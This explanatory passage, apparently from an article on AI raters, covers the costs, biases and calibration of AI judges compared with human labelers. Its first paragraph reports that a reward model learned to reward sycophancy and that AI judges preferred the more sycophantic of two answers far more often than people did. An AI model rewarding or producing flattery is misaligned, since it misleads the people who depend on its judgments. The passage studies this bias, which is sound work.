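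The evidence for language models is less direct. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a reward model trained on the preferences of Gemma, an AI model instructed to follow written principles. The principles discouraged sycophancy, but the reward model still learned to reward it. Gemma may have acquired its preference for sycophancy from human feedback, but the experiment doesn't establish where it came from. AI judges can also have preferences that people lack. In tests by Bharadwaj and colleagues, AI judges preferred the more sycophantic of two answers roughly 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

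None of these studies examined whether the effect of a particular rating condition, such as tiredness or a screen layout, carries over from human raters to an AI judge of chatbot answers. Reiter and colleagues found that joint labeling affected people and models in opposite ways, which suggests that models don't simply copy people's responses to a layout.

### What AI raters make easier

The clearest advantage of AI raters is that they are cheap to test. Reiter and colleagues paid about $12 for GPT-5.4 to label 3,000 tweets three times under one version of the task. At 50 cents per judgment, 9,000 human judgments would cost $4,500. An AI judge can also label the same pair under every condition without remembering its earlier answers, as long as each request starts a new conversation. This avoids the practice and carryover effects that complicate such experiments with people. Putting six tweets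 in one request gave up some of this protection. It cut costs by about 76% but lowered the share marked offensive by an average of 5.9 points.

A model's stated confidence can help developers find sensitive labels. In about 93% of comparisons for GPT-5.4, a tweet whose label changed between versions had lower average confidence than one whose label stayed the same. But confidence doesn't show which version is right, and asking models for it raised the share of tweets they marked as offensive, by an average of 2.3 percentage points.

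Developers can also average over versions of the task, so the result depends less on one arbitrary choice. If each version independently shifted the share of marked tweets by about 5.6 points, the average of 12 versions would typically be off by about 1.6 points. But averaging won't remove a bias that all the versions share, or differences between models.

Developers still need to compare AI labels with human labels. The models' median agreement with the human majority label was 0.54, lower than their agreement with themselves across versions. Developers should also repeat these tests over time, because a provider can update a model without changing its name, which in effect changes the rater pool without notice.
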